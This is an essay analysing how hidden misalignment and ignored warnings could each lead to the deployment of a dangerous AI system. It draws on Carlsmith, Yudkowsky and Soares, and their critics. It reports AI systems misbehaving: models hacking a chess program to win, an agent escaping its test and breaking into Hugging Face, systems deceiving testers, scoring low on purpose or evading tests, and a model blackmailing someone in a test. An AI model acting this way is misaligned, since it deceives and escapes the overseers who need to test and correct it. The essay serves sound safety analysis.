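# Hidden misalignment and ignored warnings as two routes to deploying dangerous AI, and how they should be counted in risk estimates

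## Why would anyone deploy a dangerous AI system?

Many researchers worry that people could lose control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In the scenario considered here, a company builds a system that outperforms people at tasks such as research, strategy and persuasion. The system pursues aims that its developers did not intend, and in doing so permanently takes power from people. Some experts think this could lead to human extinction, while others find the whole idea implausible.

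An argument for an AI catastrophe has to establish several claims: someone can build the system, its aims turn out wrong, someone deploys it where it can do damage, and no one manages to stop it afterwards. The third claim, that people would in fact deploy a dangerous system, is the *deployment step*. It seems odd, since the people who run AI companies would be among the victims. Defenders of the argument usually describe two routes to deployment. Either the developers fail to notice the danger, or they get a warning and go ahead anyway.

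### Misalignment and deployment

*Misalignment* means that an AI system has or acts on aims that its developers did not intend. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as aligned with a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends it to pursue. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* (Fenwick and Qureshi, 2025), an article published by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a small example of misalignment. Researchers asked some AI models to win at chess, and the models hacked the chess program so that it declared an instant checkmate. This met the request as worded but was not what the researchers meant.

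When Fenwick and Qureshi use words like "aims" for an AI system, they mean that it models outcomes, works out how to reach them and takes steps to get there. Such words make some people uneasy, but used this way they don't imply feelings or malice. In July 2026, an agent running on OpenAI's models escaped its test environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Headlines called the agent "rogue". The cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward, quoted in Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (2026), disagreed, saying that someone had given the agent a task and it cheated. Both descriptions are compatible with misalignment in the sense used here, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) treats the incident as misalignment.

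The misalignment that matters for catastrophe is the narrower kind that could lead a system to seek power over people. Money, computing resources and staying switched on are useful for almost any long-term aim, so a system that plans well may pursue them whatever its final aim is. The strength of the evidence for this is still disputed. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of properties such as deception and self-preservation and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". They were rating the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the event, and their judgment covers systems available up to mid-2025.

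*Deployment* means putting an AI system into a position of real influence. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, places it at the point where a system leaves the laboratory or testing environment and begins to affect the world, even if only through people who follow its instructions. That point can be hard to identify. For example, OpenAI first gave a few people access to its language model GPT-3, then gave others limited access that the company still controlled. Carlsmith treats deployment as a single moment for simplicity, which mostly does no harm.

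Deployment also includes giving a system influence inside the company that developed it. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) ties deployment to users in real-world settings, which may suggest customers. But a company that uses a model for its own research, with access to its own computers, gives it real influence before any customer uses it. What a system can access matters more than who uses it. A system that can run code and rent computing power has many more opportunities to cause harm than a customer-service chatbot.

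A system might also gain influence that no one decided to give it, by breaking out of a test. Carlsmith calls this "unintentional deployment". The Hugging Face episode was partly a case of this, since the agent was supposed to stay inside the test. This problem is separate from the two routes, which concern people who make bad decisions about deployment.

### Why difficulty is not enough

Even if making advanced AI safe turns out to be very hard, disaster does not necessarily follow. Carlsmith gives the example of planes. If engineers could not build planes that reliably stayed in the air, the result after some early accidents would be "people not flying", rather than people dying in crashes all the time.

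The same holds for ordinary AI products. If developers cannot give house-cleaning robots the right objectives, Carlsmith expects the market for these robots to struggle, rather than the robots to be widely sold and kill many cats. Failure is also expensive. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly, with tens of billions more in cancelled orders. People have an even stronger incentive to prevent a failure that could kill them. For example, everyone who works on a doomsday virus has a reason to keep it in the laboratory.

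So difficulty alone results at most in a technology that people don't use, or use only where its faults do little harm. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about how control could be lost. Systems would need sufficient capabilities and a propensity to use them harmfully, and humans would have to deploy those systems where they had the opportunity to do so, with all three conditions necessary for the scenario to occur.

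The plane example is convincing for reasons that may not apply to AI. People can see that planes are crashing without understanding aerodynamics, and passengers who see the danger can stay at home and have every motive to. A misaligned AI system could hide the danger by performing well in every test until it has real influence. Even if developers saw the danger, competition could weaken their motive to hold back, if they expected a rival to go ahead and take the profits, or expected to share in the damage anyway.

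People could learn from plane crashes because the damage from each crash didn't keep spreading. Carlsmith thinks a highly capable system that seeks power is more like an escaped virus, which can spread and becomes harder to contain as it does. If so, waiting to learn caution from the first few disasters is a poor plan. None of this shows that anyone would deploy such a system. But the claim that people would simply not use it assumes that they would know about the danger, which hidden misalignment could prevent, and that they would heed warnings, which they might not.

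### The two routes

Fenwick and Qureshi's case has five main claims. The fourth is that people might create power-seeking AI systems without enough safeguards, despite the risks. They give two reasons to doubt that companies would hold back from something so dangerous. The first is that "people may think AI systems are safe, when they in fact are not." The second is that "people may dismiss the risks or feel incentivised to downplay them."

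Deploying a dangerous system in the mistaken belief that it is safe requires *hidden misalignment*, meaning misalignment that the people deciding on deployment do not recognise when they decide. The system must be misaligned, the developers' checks must fail to reveal it, and the people in charge must treat those checks as good enough. Developers don't ship products that visibly fail at their job, and Carlsmith expects even quite reckless developers to test extensively before release, so the candidates for this route are systems that look useful and well behaved.

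Misalignment can stay hidden whether or not the system is concealing it. Fenwick and Qureshi rely on the possibility of concealment, in which a capable system could act during testing as though it had the aims its developers want, or score low on purpose in tests of dangerous abilities. They describe the evidence so far as preliminary. Carlsmith points out that a system could also behave well throughout testing without any pretence, then meet situations after deployment that the tests never covered, and its developers would be just as wrong about it.

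Misalignment can also stay hidden from the people who decide whether to deploy a system, even when others know about it. For example, an engineer might find something alarming, but the finding never reaches whoever approves the launch.

The other route requires an *ignored warning*, meaning evidence of danger that reaches the people deciding whether to deploy the system but does not stop them. The evidence may come from the checks, an outside critic, or an earlier accident. They may disbelieve the evidence, or they may believe it and accept the risk.

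Fenwick and Qureshi list several reasons someone might deploy a dangerous AI system. Some decision-makers find the whole argument for extreme risk unpersuasive. Others may think the risk is worth taking for rewards such as wealth or a cure for disease. AI might improve so fast that there is little time to weigh the risks. It might also improve slowly enough for people to become complacent after a long run of minor incidents without a catastrophe. Such an incident is called a *warning shot* because it is visible and survivable but is evidence of something larger to come. Rivalry between companies and between governments is another reason. A developer might even race ahead out of concern for safety, because it thinks a competitor's plans are more dangerous.

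A small incident in 2026 resembled an ignored warning, though it involved a test rather than a launch. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on June 27 to suspicious activity by its agents, and that the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. People who deploy a dangerous system despite warnings will probably also have evidence and judge it insufficient, rather than know that the system will kill everyone and deploy it anyway. On the extreme case, Carlsmith allows that some people would knowingly run a real risk of their own deaths for power, national advantage or scientific discovery, though probably not an overwhelming risk.

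### A car with bad brakes

The rest of the subject needs a few ideas from logic and probability, which a used-car sale can illustrate. A dealer sells a customer a car with failing brakes. The dealer either missed the fault or knew about it.

That last sentence is a *disjunction*, an "A or B" statement, which is true if at least one of its parts is true. "The brakes are faulty and a customer buys the car" is a *conjunction*, an "A and B" statement, which is true only if all its parts are. Adding an alternative to a disjunction can never make it less probable, so someone who wants a high estimate has a motive to list alternatives. Adding a condition to a conjunction can never make it more probable, so someone who wants a low estimate has a motive to list conditions.

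Events are *mutually exclusive* when they cannot both happen in the same case. At the moment of sale, the dealer cannot both know about a particular fault and be unaware of it. Over a year, though, the same dealer could easily miss the faults in some cars and knowingly sell other faulty ones.

Suppose a mechanic tells a car dealer that a car's brakes feel soft, and the dealer dismisses the warning and sells the car. This sale could reasonably be classed as one where the dealer missed the fault or one where the dealer knew about it. It fits the first category if "missed it" means that the dealer did not believe there was a fault, and the second if "knew" means that the dealer had been told. Using both definitions at once would count the same sale twice.

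*Conditional probability* is the probability of one thing given another. Suppose the dealer finds faults in 40 cars and sells 10 of them anyway. The probability of a sale, given that the dealer knows of the fault, is then one in four. It should be far higher when the dealer has missed the fault, because the car looks like any other to the dealer. An injured customer's lawyer wants the probability that the dealer knew of the fault, given that the car was sold, which is easily confused with the probability of a sale given that the dealer knew.

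"The dealer missed the fault or knew about it" is true of every faulty car on the lot, including those that are never sold. A careful dealer finds most of the faults and repairs or scraps the cars. So we can't infer from this statement how many faulty cars end up on the road. To estimate that, we need to know how often the dealer misses a fault, and how often the dealer sells the car when the fault was missed and when it was known.

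### What needs settling

Hidden misalignment and ignored warnings may seem inconsistent as routes to deploying a dangerous AI system. People who warn of catastrophe seem to say both that the danger will be too well hidden for anyone to see and that people will see it and carry on. A critic may suspect that the case was built so that no evidence could count against it, because if developers find nothing, the danger is hidden, and if they find something, they will ignore it. Whether this complaint is fair depends on what exactly each claim asserts and whether both concern the same system at the same time.

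Even if hidden misalignment and ignored warnings are consistent with each other as routes to deployment, that would not settle how to combine their probabilities. Two routes can carry more risk than one, but how much more depends on how often each situation arises and what developers would do in it. It also depends on whether something like competition makes both failures more likely at once, since it could shorten testing and weaken the response to bad results.

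In 2021 Carlsmith asked a number of researchers for their probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, and the answers that Fenwick and Qureshi report range from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Because estimates differ so much, it is worth checking whether presenting two routes to deployment has pushed some of them higher than the assumptions behind them justify. *Inflation* here means that mismatch, which is different from being too pessimistic. Someone who thinks developers will miss most dangerous systems and deploy nearly all of the ones they miss should give the deployment step a high probability, and that estimate would not be inflated.

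## How do published arguments use the two routes?

Some of the main published arguments for AI catastrophe list hidden misalignment and ignored warnings as independent reasons, either of which would be enough without the other. Others arrange them as stages, where one happens and later the other does. None treats them as rivals, where accepting one means giving up the other. Joseph Carlsmith's report, the most detailed treatment of deployment, presents them as independent reasons in some places and as stages in others. It assigns numbers to its steps, but no separate number to either route.

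### How a developer decides

Carlsmith imagines a company or government that has a finished system and can deploy it, test it further, retrain it or scrap it. The system is in fact dangerous, in the sense that it will seek power in unintended ways in some situation it will meet after deployment. Carlsmith then asks why anyone would deploy it, and splits the answer into what the decision-makers believe about the system's safety and what they expect to gain or lose.

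Their beliefs can be wrong for many reasons. They may have put little effort into testing, or have poor tools for it. Conditions after launch may differ from those in the tests, or the system may deceive the people testing it. A field that has never dealt with a badly misaligned system may not take the possibility seriously.

The gains from deployment include profit, prestige, cures for diseases and keeping up with a rival. Carlsmith notes that some of these would come even from a dangerous system, since it could make money for a while before causing trouble, and its owners might expect to contain the trouble. The harm that failure would do to the decision-makers and everyone else counts against deployment.

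Carlsmith combines all this into an expected value, which weights each outcome by its probability. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company values launching a safe system at 100 and launching a dangerous one at −1,000. If it is 95% sure that the system is safe, launching is worth 95 − 50 = 45, so it launches. If it is only 80% sure, launching is worth 80 − 200 = −120, so it doesn't. But if a rival is about to launch and the company values falling behind at −150, launching is the smaller loss, so the company launches even though it believes there is a one in five chance that the system is dangerous.

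The launch at 95% is close to a pure case of hidden misalignment, and the launch at 80% is an ignored warning. But the same calculation produces both, and it contains no dividing line between them. At 90% the launch is worth −10, so even a mild worry about a rival would lead the company to launch, having partly missed the danger and partly accepted it.

Carlsmith calls this a toy model, and real decision-makers might not do this calculation. The model also treats them as a single person, so it leaves out cases where an engineer's alarming result never reaches the person approving the launch.

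### What makes a bad decision more likely

Carlsmith picks out four influences on these decisions: competition, the number of developers, how useful the systems are, and deception.

A company that launches a risky AI system keeps the profit while everyone shares the danger, much as with carbon emissions. Any one launch may add little risk, but many small risks add up. When companies compete, one that cuts back on safety gives its rivals a reason to do the same, which puts more pressure on the first company. Carlsmith doesn't think this has to happen. Drug companies also benefit from being first to market, but there has been no race to the bottom on drug safety, possibly because regulation, legal liability and market pressure prevent one.

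Having more developers makes both routes more likely, since one may be overconfident about its own system and another may understand the danger but care less about it. Even if most are careful, one careless developer may be enough for a dangerous system to be deployed. Developers that spend less on safety can also spend more on making their systems powerful, so the least careful developers could end up with the strongest systems. Carlsmith adds that the more responsible developers may also have more talent and resources, which would make this less likely.

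A system's usefulness affects both the beliefs and the incentives of the people deciding whether to deploy it. Good performance in testing makes the system look safe, and it also means they give up more by holding it back.

Deception affects what developers believe, and it could extend to the tests designed to catch it. Carlsmith expects people to see clumsy forms of deception early on and to catch them as easily as adults catch children lying. It is harder to catch lies from something much cleverer than oneself. A developer who understands this will know that clean test results prove less than they seem to, and some developers will deploy anyway. So deception, the most obvious source of hidden misalignment, can still lead to developers knowingly taking a risk.

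### The engineered chimpanzees

To show why people might use systems they know to be risky, Carlsmith imagines a new species of chimpanzee, genetically engineered to be much more intelligent than humans. Scientists keep the chimps in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment for solving problems. The chimps can design vaccines, clean energy technology and winning military strategies. They don't care about helping humans for its own sake, and would seize power in some circumstances if that got them more food and entertainment.

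Then a pandemic begins, and everyone knows that the chimps could quickly design a vaccine. Other people want help to win a Senate race or make a billion dollars. Those who refuse to use the chimps lose to those who do. Each use gives the chimps more influence. Even if they cooperate sincerely at first, they eventually come across opportunities that make seizing power worthwhile.

The story mainly illustrates people going ahead despite a known danger, because everyone in it knows what the chimps are like. It later involves a smaller mistake, since the users may be right about how the chimps behave now but wrong about how they will behave once their circumstances change.

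The analogy explains well how the pressure builds up. No one has to be generally reckless, because each user has a particular purpose that seems important enough. The analogy shows less well what developers could do about the problem. The chimps arrive with their aims already in place, whereas AI developers control much of the process that shapes a system and can retrain it. The story also stipulates that the chimps would seize power in some circumstances. Real developers would be arguing about whether their system would do the same, so anyone who wanted to go ahead would have a respectable reason to do so.

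### Where Carlsmith puts the "or"

Carlsmith's formal argument has six premises, and deployment comes in through the third rather than as a premise of its own. The third premise is that advanced systems that would not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that would, but that are "at least superficially attractive to deploy anyway". Carlsmith adds in parentheses that this may be so "even if relevant decision-makers don't know this", which allows for hidden misalignment without requiring it.

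In comments on this premise, Carlsmith is fairly cautious about deception, which requires a system with particular incentives and must go undetected by people looking for it. Carlsmith expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems in advance if no system is successfully deceiving anyone. But a dangerous system could still look attractive because decision-makers are wrong about how well they can predict and control it, "and/or" because competition and uneven caution make some of them willing to "knowingly deploy" it.

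That "and/or" means either reason would be enough, and both could apply. Carlsmith gives one probability for the whole premise, so a reader can't tell how much of it comes from developers being wrong and how much from their being reckless.

The fourth premise is that some deployed systems will go on to seek power and together do more than a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith expects a good number of warning shots before failures of that size, and says that the premise therefore requires people not to have responded to them adequately. This requirement lowers the premise's probability, whereas people's willingness to go ahead despite the evidence raises the probability of the third premise by adding another way for it to be true.

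### When warnings come and don't help

There is good reason to expect warnings. Weaker systems are more likely to misbehave where people can catch them, and are easier to stop. Carlsmith quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who argued in 2020 that if progress is gradual, people should notice a real problem well before it becomes catastrophic, and presumably won't continue with systems that keep failing in horrible ways.

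Carlsmith thinks it would be overoptimistic to rely on this. People can recognise a problem without being able to solve it, and some apparent solutions only remove the symptom. For example, if developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect. More capable systems are also better at predicting what people will catch, so incidents could become rarer whether or not anyone has fixed the cause. People might even conclude that the early incidents happened because the systems weren't intelligent enough. In both cases misalignment starts out visible and becomes hidden, even though the developers may have taken the warning seriously and tried to act on it.

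Carlsmith's remaining reason is that some developers will go ahead even when everyone knows that the existing safety methods are inadequate, because they think the risk is lower than others do or because they want the rewards. Carlsmith compares this to climate change, where emissions remain a problem even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, national leaders began to pay attention in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. But Carlsmith also notes that countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear power after several well-known accidents, perhaps by more than was sensible, and that people have largely refrained from cloning humans. Carlsmith thinks that serious AI incidents could lead to recalls, new laws or international agreements, and that these might well be enough to avert catastrophe.

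Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much more pessimistic. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues for halting the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans. In its online supplement, they begin their answer to the question "Will there be warning shots?" with "Maybe". They reason that an AI able to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop at the last second. Any accident that serves as a warning would therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and people could draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for instance, AI companies might say that the world urgently needs better AI to defend against pandemics.

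Here ignored warnings come first and hidden misalignment second. People see incidents and dismiss them while systems are weak, and the incidents stop once systems are strong enough to be deadly.

Another page of the supplement, *The Lemoine Effect*, offers an explanation for why people shrug off warnings. Blake Lemoine was a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA system was sentient. Yudkowsky and Soares think that the most easily alarmed person is the first to raise each alarm about AI, and raises it too early. Others correctly dismiss it, then keep dismissing it out of habit after the technology has improved and the alarm deserves attention. The mechanism is plausible, but a handful of episodes is weak support for the claim that all alarms about AI go this way.

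Yudkowsky and Soares use a comparison with the Apollo programme to discuss whether people can use a warning they take seriously. A fire in 1967 killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. Engineers traced it to a probable cause, a wire with worn insulation near a leaky coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven later missions that attempted a Moon landing succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI companies don't understand their systems well enough to analyse a failure this way. Instead, they say, the companies retrain a system until the bad behaviour becomes rare. This resembles Carlsmith's worry about removing only the symptom.

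Yudkowsky and Soares use COVID as an example of a warning that led to no action. Researchers still debate whether a laboratory leak caused the pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares take no side, but they think the possibility alone should have led governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. As of August 2025, such research continued largely unrestricted. They also give an example of a shock that led to drastic action: after the September 11 attacks, the United States toppled the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. They suggest that a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence in the same way, if people in government were ready to use the occasion. So they don't claim that people are bound to ignore warnings, and they don't estimate how likely this is.

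They complained in 2025 that people could dismiss AI systems' escape attempts because these had happened only in contrived laboratory settings. That excuse became harder to use after the break-in at Hugging Face.

In the supplement, *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* makes an argument of a different form, with two independent reasons to expect a catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares say that no team using anything like modern methods could build a superintelligence without causing one. They add that even if it were possible, an AI company would almost certainly fail, given the competence and seriousness they see today. A reader who rejects the claim about technology still has to address the claim about companies.

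### Arguments that spend less time on deployment

Shorter treatments tend only to list the reasons for deployment. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey for philosophers, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini organise the argument around four questions, the last of which is why people would develop and deploy dangerous systems. They answer that some people might not take the danger seriously even as evidence for it mounted, just as some are unconcerned by climate change. Competition could also lead developers to give safety too little attention. Finally, a system might appear safe during development and become dangerous afterwards, so that people realise the risk too late. They present these as separate reasons without weighting them, and say the arguments are meant to show plausibility rather than high probability.

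In their survey, Bales and colleagues rely on hidden misalignment alone to answer the objection that catastrophe is bad for business, so even companies that care only about profit will invest in safety. They reply that misaligned behaviour may be hard to foresee, in which case well-meaning developers and regulators could lack the means to prevent it. In one of their examples, which involves no deception, researchers trained an AI system to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters, and it learned to pick up shields for protection. When they moved it to a place without monsters, it went on collecting shields. Nothing in the original setting would have shown whether it was seeking protection or the shields themselves.

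Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, breaks the argument into four steps, none of which is a decision to deploy: capable systems arrive, some develop misaligned goals, some of those seek power, and humanity loses control. Deployment comes up only in the discussion of evidence, where Hadshar says that a badly specified goal would have to be subtle enough for people to deploy the system in a high-stakes setting, yet diverge extremely from what they intended after deployment. It would be hard for a goal to meet both conditions. A health-care screening program from 2019 is a milder case of a faulty goal in a deployed system. Its developers had trained it to predict the cost of patients' care. Because less money was spent on Black patients, who had unequal access to care, the program rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic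 illnesses.

An argument can also cover the whole deployment step with a single premise. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) sets out a common argument that begins with the claim that humanity will soon develop and deploy a wide range of misaligned artificial agents. How believable this is depends on how bad the misalignment has to be. The paper gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on humans drinking green tea. This system is misaligned on a broad definition, and its deployment would need no special explanation, since a developer might not notice the quirk or might reasonably not care. But an argument for catastrophe needs much worse misalignment, such as agents that care far too little about humans losing power. The premise needs at least one of the two routes to explain why anyone would deploy such agents, and as stated it includes neither.

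### Recent arguments

Linch (2026), in *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps*, relies almost entirely on hidden misalignment. Linch argues that developers can't specify what modern AI systems will want or verify what they will do. Developers patch systems that openly defy users, because such defiance is embarrassing, so obvious failures should become less common for a while. But systems are also getting better at recognising tests, and can hide signs of unwanted goals. Linch mentions companies cutting corners on safety under competitive pressure only in the conclusion, as something that regulation might reduce. The argument therefore doesn't depend on anyone ignoring a warning, and Linch gives no probability for the catastrophe.

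Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes a more moderate argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He rejects the idea that training inevitably makes AI systems seek power. But they do develop strange and unwanted behaviour, and he thinks a dangerous form of it could arise in training and not show up in tests, because models behave differently in different circumstances. He calls this a real risk with a "measurable probability" but gives no figure. He also discusses ignored warnings, though the people ignoring them are mainly American policymakers, some of whom deny that AI poses any risks. These policymakers don't decide when a company launches a product, but they could constrain the people who do.

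Others make the charge against the companies themselves. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Gambling implies knowing that there is a risk. Amodei also says there is one, but thinks the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully. Coxon and Amodei's disagreement here is about whether the risk is acceptable and doesn't involve hidden misalignment.

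A later essay by Carlsmith, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, shows that ignoring a warning need not be foolish. Carlsmith imagines two countries racing to build superintelligence. Your country thinks the chance of human extinction is 50% if it gets there first and 60% if the other country does. If the other country is rushing, you have a strong reason to rush too. But suppose the risk falls to 10% if both go slowly. Then, as long as the other country holds back, rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk, and you may well prefer to hold back too. Your country knows the same amount about the danger in both cases, but whether it goes ahead depends on what it expects its rival to do. Carlsmith adds that a country that doesn't believe in the danger may rush whatever the other one does.

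The same essay distinguishes progress on safety, the evaluation of risk, and restraint in building more capable systems. This roughly separates the two routes, because misalignment stays hidden when evaluation fails, and people go ahead despite the evaluation's results when restraint fails.

War could weaken restraint further. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that countries in smaller conflicts might deploy AI agents hastily, because time is short and losing seems worse than the risk of misalignment. The paper labels this an assumption and notes that a country at war might instead be more careful with a new and unpredictable system, because a failure on the battlefield can be disastrous.

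Like Carlsmith, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, present the dangers both as separate pathways and as steps in a single sequence. The pathways to catastrophe include misaligned systems acting on their own, failures within organisations, and deployment driven by competition. These can interact, but any of them could start a disaster. The sequence is a series of protective barriers that would have to fail, including evaluation and governance. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to estimate the probability of extinction. Anyone making such an estimate would first have to decide whether a dangerous system has to get past both evaluation and governance, or only one of them.

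## Do the two claims contradict each other?

Critics of the two-route argument can object that its claims about hidden misalignment and ignored warnings contradict each other, and that together they can be used to explain away any test result. These objections need separate answers because the claims could be consistent and still be impossible to test.

### One system at one moment

When a company approves the launch of a dangerously misaligned system, the people in charge either recognise that it is dangerously misaligned or they don't, so claiming both about the same launch is a contradiction. The probabilities of the two can't add up to more than 100%. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that the developers of a particular system won't recognise its misalignment can give at most a 20% chance that they will.

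The usual argument joins the two claims with "or", so someone can expect a dangerous launch without knowing whether ignorance or recklessness will cause it. The claims contradict each other only if someone makes both about the same decision. Carlsmith's "and/or" also allows both to be true, but it covers many decision-makers, so one could launch a dangerous system out of ignorance and another out of recklessness.

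### Different systems, developers and dates

Most arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe concern many systems over many years. In that setting the two claims are compatible, because one developer can miss a danger while another knowingly accepts one.

The two failures can also happen at different times. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to dismiss the misbehaviour of weak systems and later to miss the danger in strong ones. The order could also be reversed if a company launched a system without knowing about a problem, then discovered it and kept the system running because customers depended on it. Chatbots that flatter their users are a mild example of a fault that continued after it was discovered. Yudkowsky and Soares note in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that the flattery was still a problem in August 2025, months after widely reported cases in which users became psychotic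 or killed themselves.

The claims don't contradict each other if they apply at different times, with open misbehaviour first and concealment later. But anyone who expects this sequence has to explain why the early evidence wouldn't make developers suspicious. Developers who have watched weaker systems lie and try to escape have good reason to distrust a stronger one that behaves perfectly, because they know it could be dangerous even if they don't know that it is.

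Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the early evidence is unlikely to look alarming enough. They write that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, so there may be no unmistakable sign of danger while systems are still too weak to do much harm. Dismissing alarms can also become a habit, as in their account of the Lemoine effect. Around 2010, some people argued that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. Yudkowsky and Soares think both have now happened and that hardly anyone reacted.

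### Would gradual progress expose the problem?

Ben Garfinkel's objection to this story is that gradual progress would expose a real problem in time. The signs he had in mind were a system's goals visibly diverging from what its developers wanted, or the system starting to fail in a new way when its circumstances changed. He knew of no examples in 2020, but he thought that if any appeared, researchers would have time to work on solutions and people would "presumably or hopefully" not press on regardless.

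The objection counts against both routes, since early failures would make the danger visible and people would respond. The word "hopefully" suggests that Garfinkel was less sure that people would respond. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made a similar case in a conversation summarised in *Why AI risk might be solved*. Shah was optimistic that people would see the problems in advance and fix them, because nobody wants to build misaligned AI. Shah thought the disagreement with more worried researchers was probably about whether AI developers would really solve the problems or apply patches that stop working as systems improve.

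The main reply is that weak systems may make visible mistakes while stronger ones don't. To seek power deliberately, a system has to understand what power would let it do, and to avoid being stopped, it has to understand what people are watching for and how they would react. These abilities are closely related, and Carlsmith points out that they might develop at nearly the same time. The period in which systems seek power clumsily and get caught could then be short or never happen, even if AI as a whole improves slowly.

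Simple test evasion doesn't require understanding. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast simulated organisms copied themselves. After each mutation, Ofria's program measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop copying during the test. Ofria then varied the test conditions to make them harder to recognise. The organisms evolved to use their speed-boosting behaviours only some of the time, so some of them passed the test.

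This supports the worry about patches, because Ofria's fix changed how the organisms evaded the test but didn't stop them from evading it. It also supports Garfinkel, because Ofria found out what was happening. But the organisms were not aware that anyone was watching, and they couldn't adapt to Ofria's suspicions as a clever system might.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, defend the gradual view in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They are responding to Yudkowsky and Soares, who say that engineers will get only one try at aligning a superintelligence. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is a long middle ground between being powerless and being able to take over the world. They place Microsoft there, because nobody could easily shut it off but it couldn't easily wipe out humanity. They argue that AI systems will pass through this middle ground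 too, which will give people time to observe and correct problems. They add that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company kept releasing models and fixing the faults it found.

There will probably be such a middle period unless AI improves extremely fast. But it helps only if the systems in it reveal their problems, and a system strong enough to resist control in some circumstances may also be clever enough to wait for a better opportunity. OpenAI's record is good evidence that developers can reduce faults they can see, but much weaker evidence about faults they can't. Garfinkel's objection therefore makes it hard to believe that misalignment would stay hidden throughout a slow process, but the most capable systems could still be the ones that hide it.

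### When the evidence is ambiguous

Suppose a dangerous model tries to escape in 3 out of 100 runs of a contrived laboratory test. Some engineers are alarmed, while others think the model was playing a role the test suggested. The company's managers raise their estimate of the probability that the model is dangerously misaligned from 5% to 15%, then launch it.

Like the sale of the car with soft brakes, this launch fits both routes. Hidden misalignment and an ignored warning can overlap when people dismiss the evidence, even though people can't both recognise a danger and fail to recognise it.

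Whether these managers recognised the danger depends on how likely they had to think it was. They recognised it if a 10% suspicion is enough, but not if they had to think it more likely than not. Motives can also affect what they believe. Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers have an incentive to play down worrying evidence even to themselves, and they doubt that experts will ever agree on what a single observation means.

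Because of this vagueness, a commentator could easily, without noticing, describe the same launch as hidden misalignment when arguing that tests don't work and as recklessness when arguing that nobody can trust AI companies. The charge of contradiction is correct against someone who does this. The remedy is to decide beforehand how strong a suspicion counts as recognition, and to apply that standard to every launch.

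### The charge that no evidence could count

Yudkowsky and Soares predict that current training methods will produce AI systems with strange and dangerous motives. Barnett and colleagues' main complaint is about evidence. They argue that a theory about current methods should have testable consequences for current systems. A theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligence is "functionally unfalsifiable", meaning that no observation made in time could show it to be wrong.

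Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that its training didn't cover, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because its developers trained it repeatedly until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues respond that one could doubt anyone's friendliness in the same way. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everybody, but they argue that no one should take the murder plot seriously without specific evidence for it.

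Barnett and colleagues also object to how Yudkowsky and Soares treat bad behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares say their theory of alien motives predicts cases such as a model blackmailing someone in a test and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that such behaviour is rare, and recognisably human rather than alien. If they are right, Yudkowsky and Soares count bad behaviour as support for their theory but hardly count good behaviour against it. Barnett and colleagues don't discuss ignored warnings, so their objection concerns only the claim that misalignment is hidden.

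The cookie comparison works because people have long experience of colleagues who bring cookies, and poisonings are extremely rare. Nobody has comparable experience of AI systems that could take over. The comparison also leaves out training. If an office dismissed everyone who failed to bring cookies, bringing them would reveal little about who was generous, but it wouldn't suggest that anyone was a poisoner. Similarly, a high estimate of danger requires more than showing that friendly behaviour is weak evidence of good motives. It needs a separate argument, which Yudkowsky and Soares try to supply from theory.

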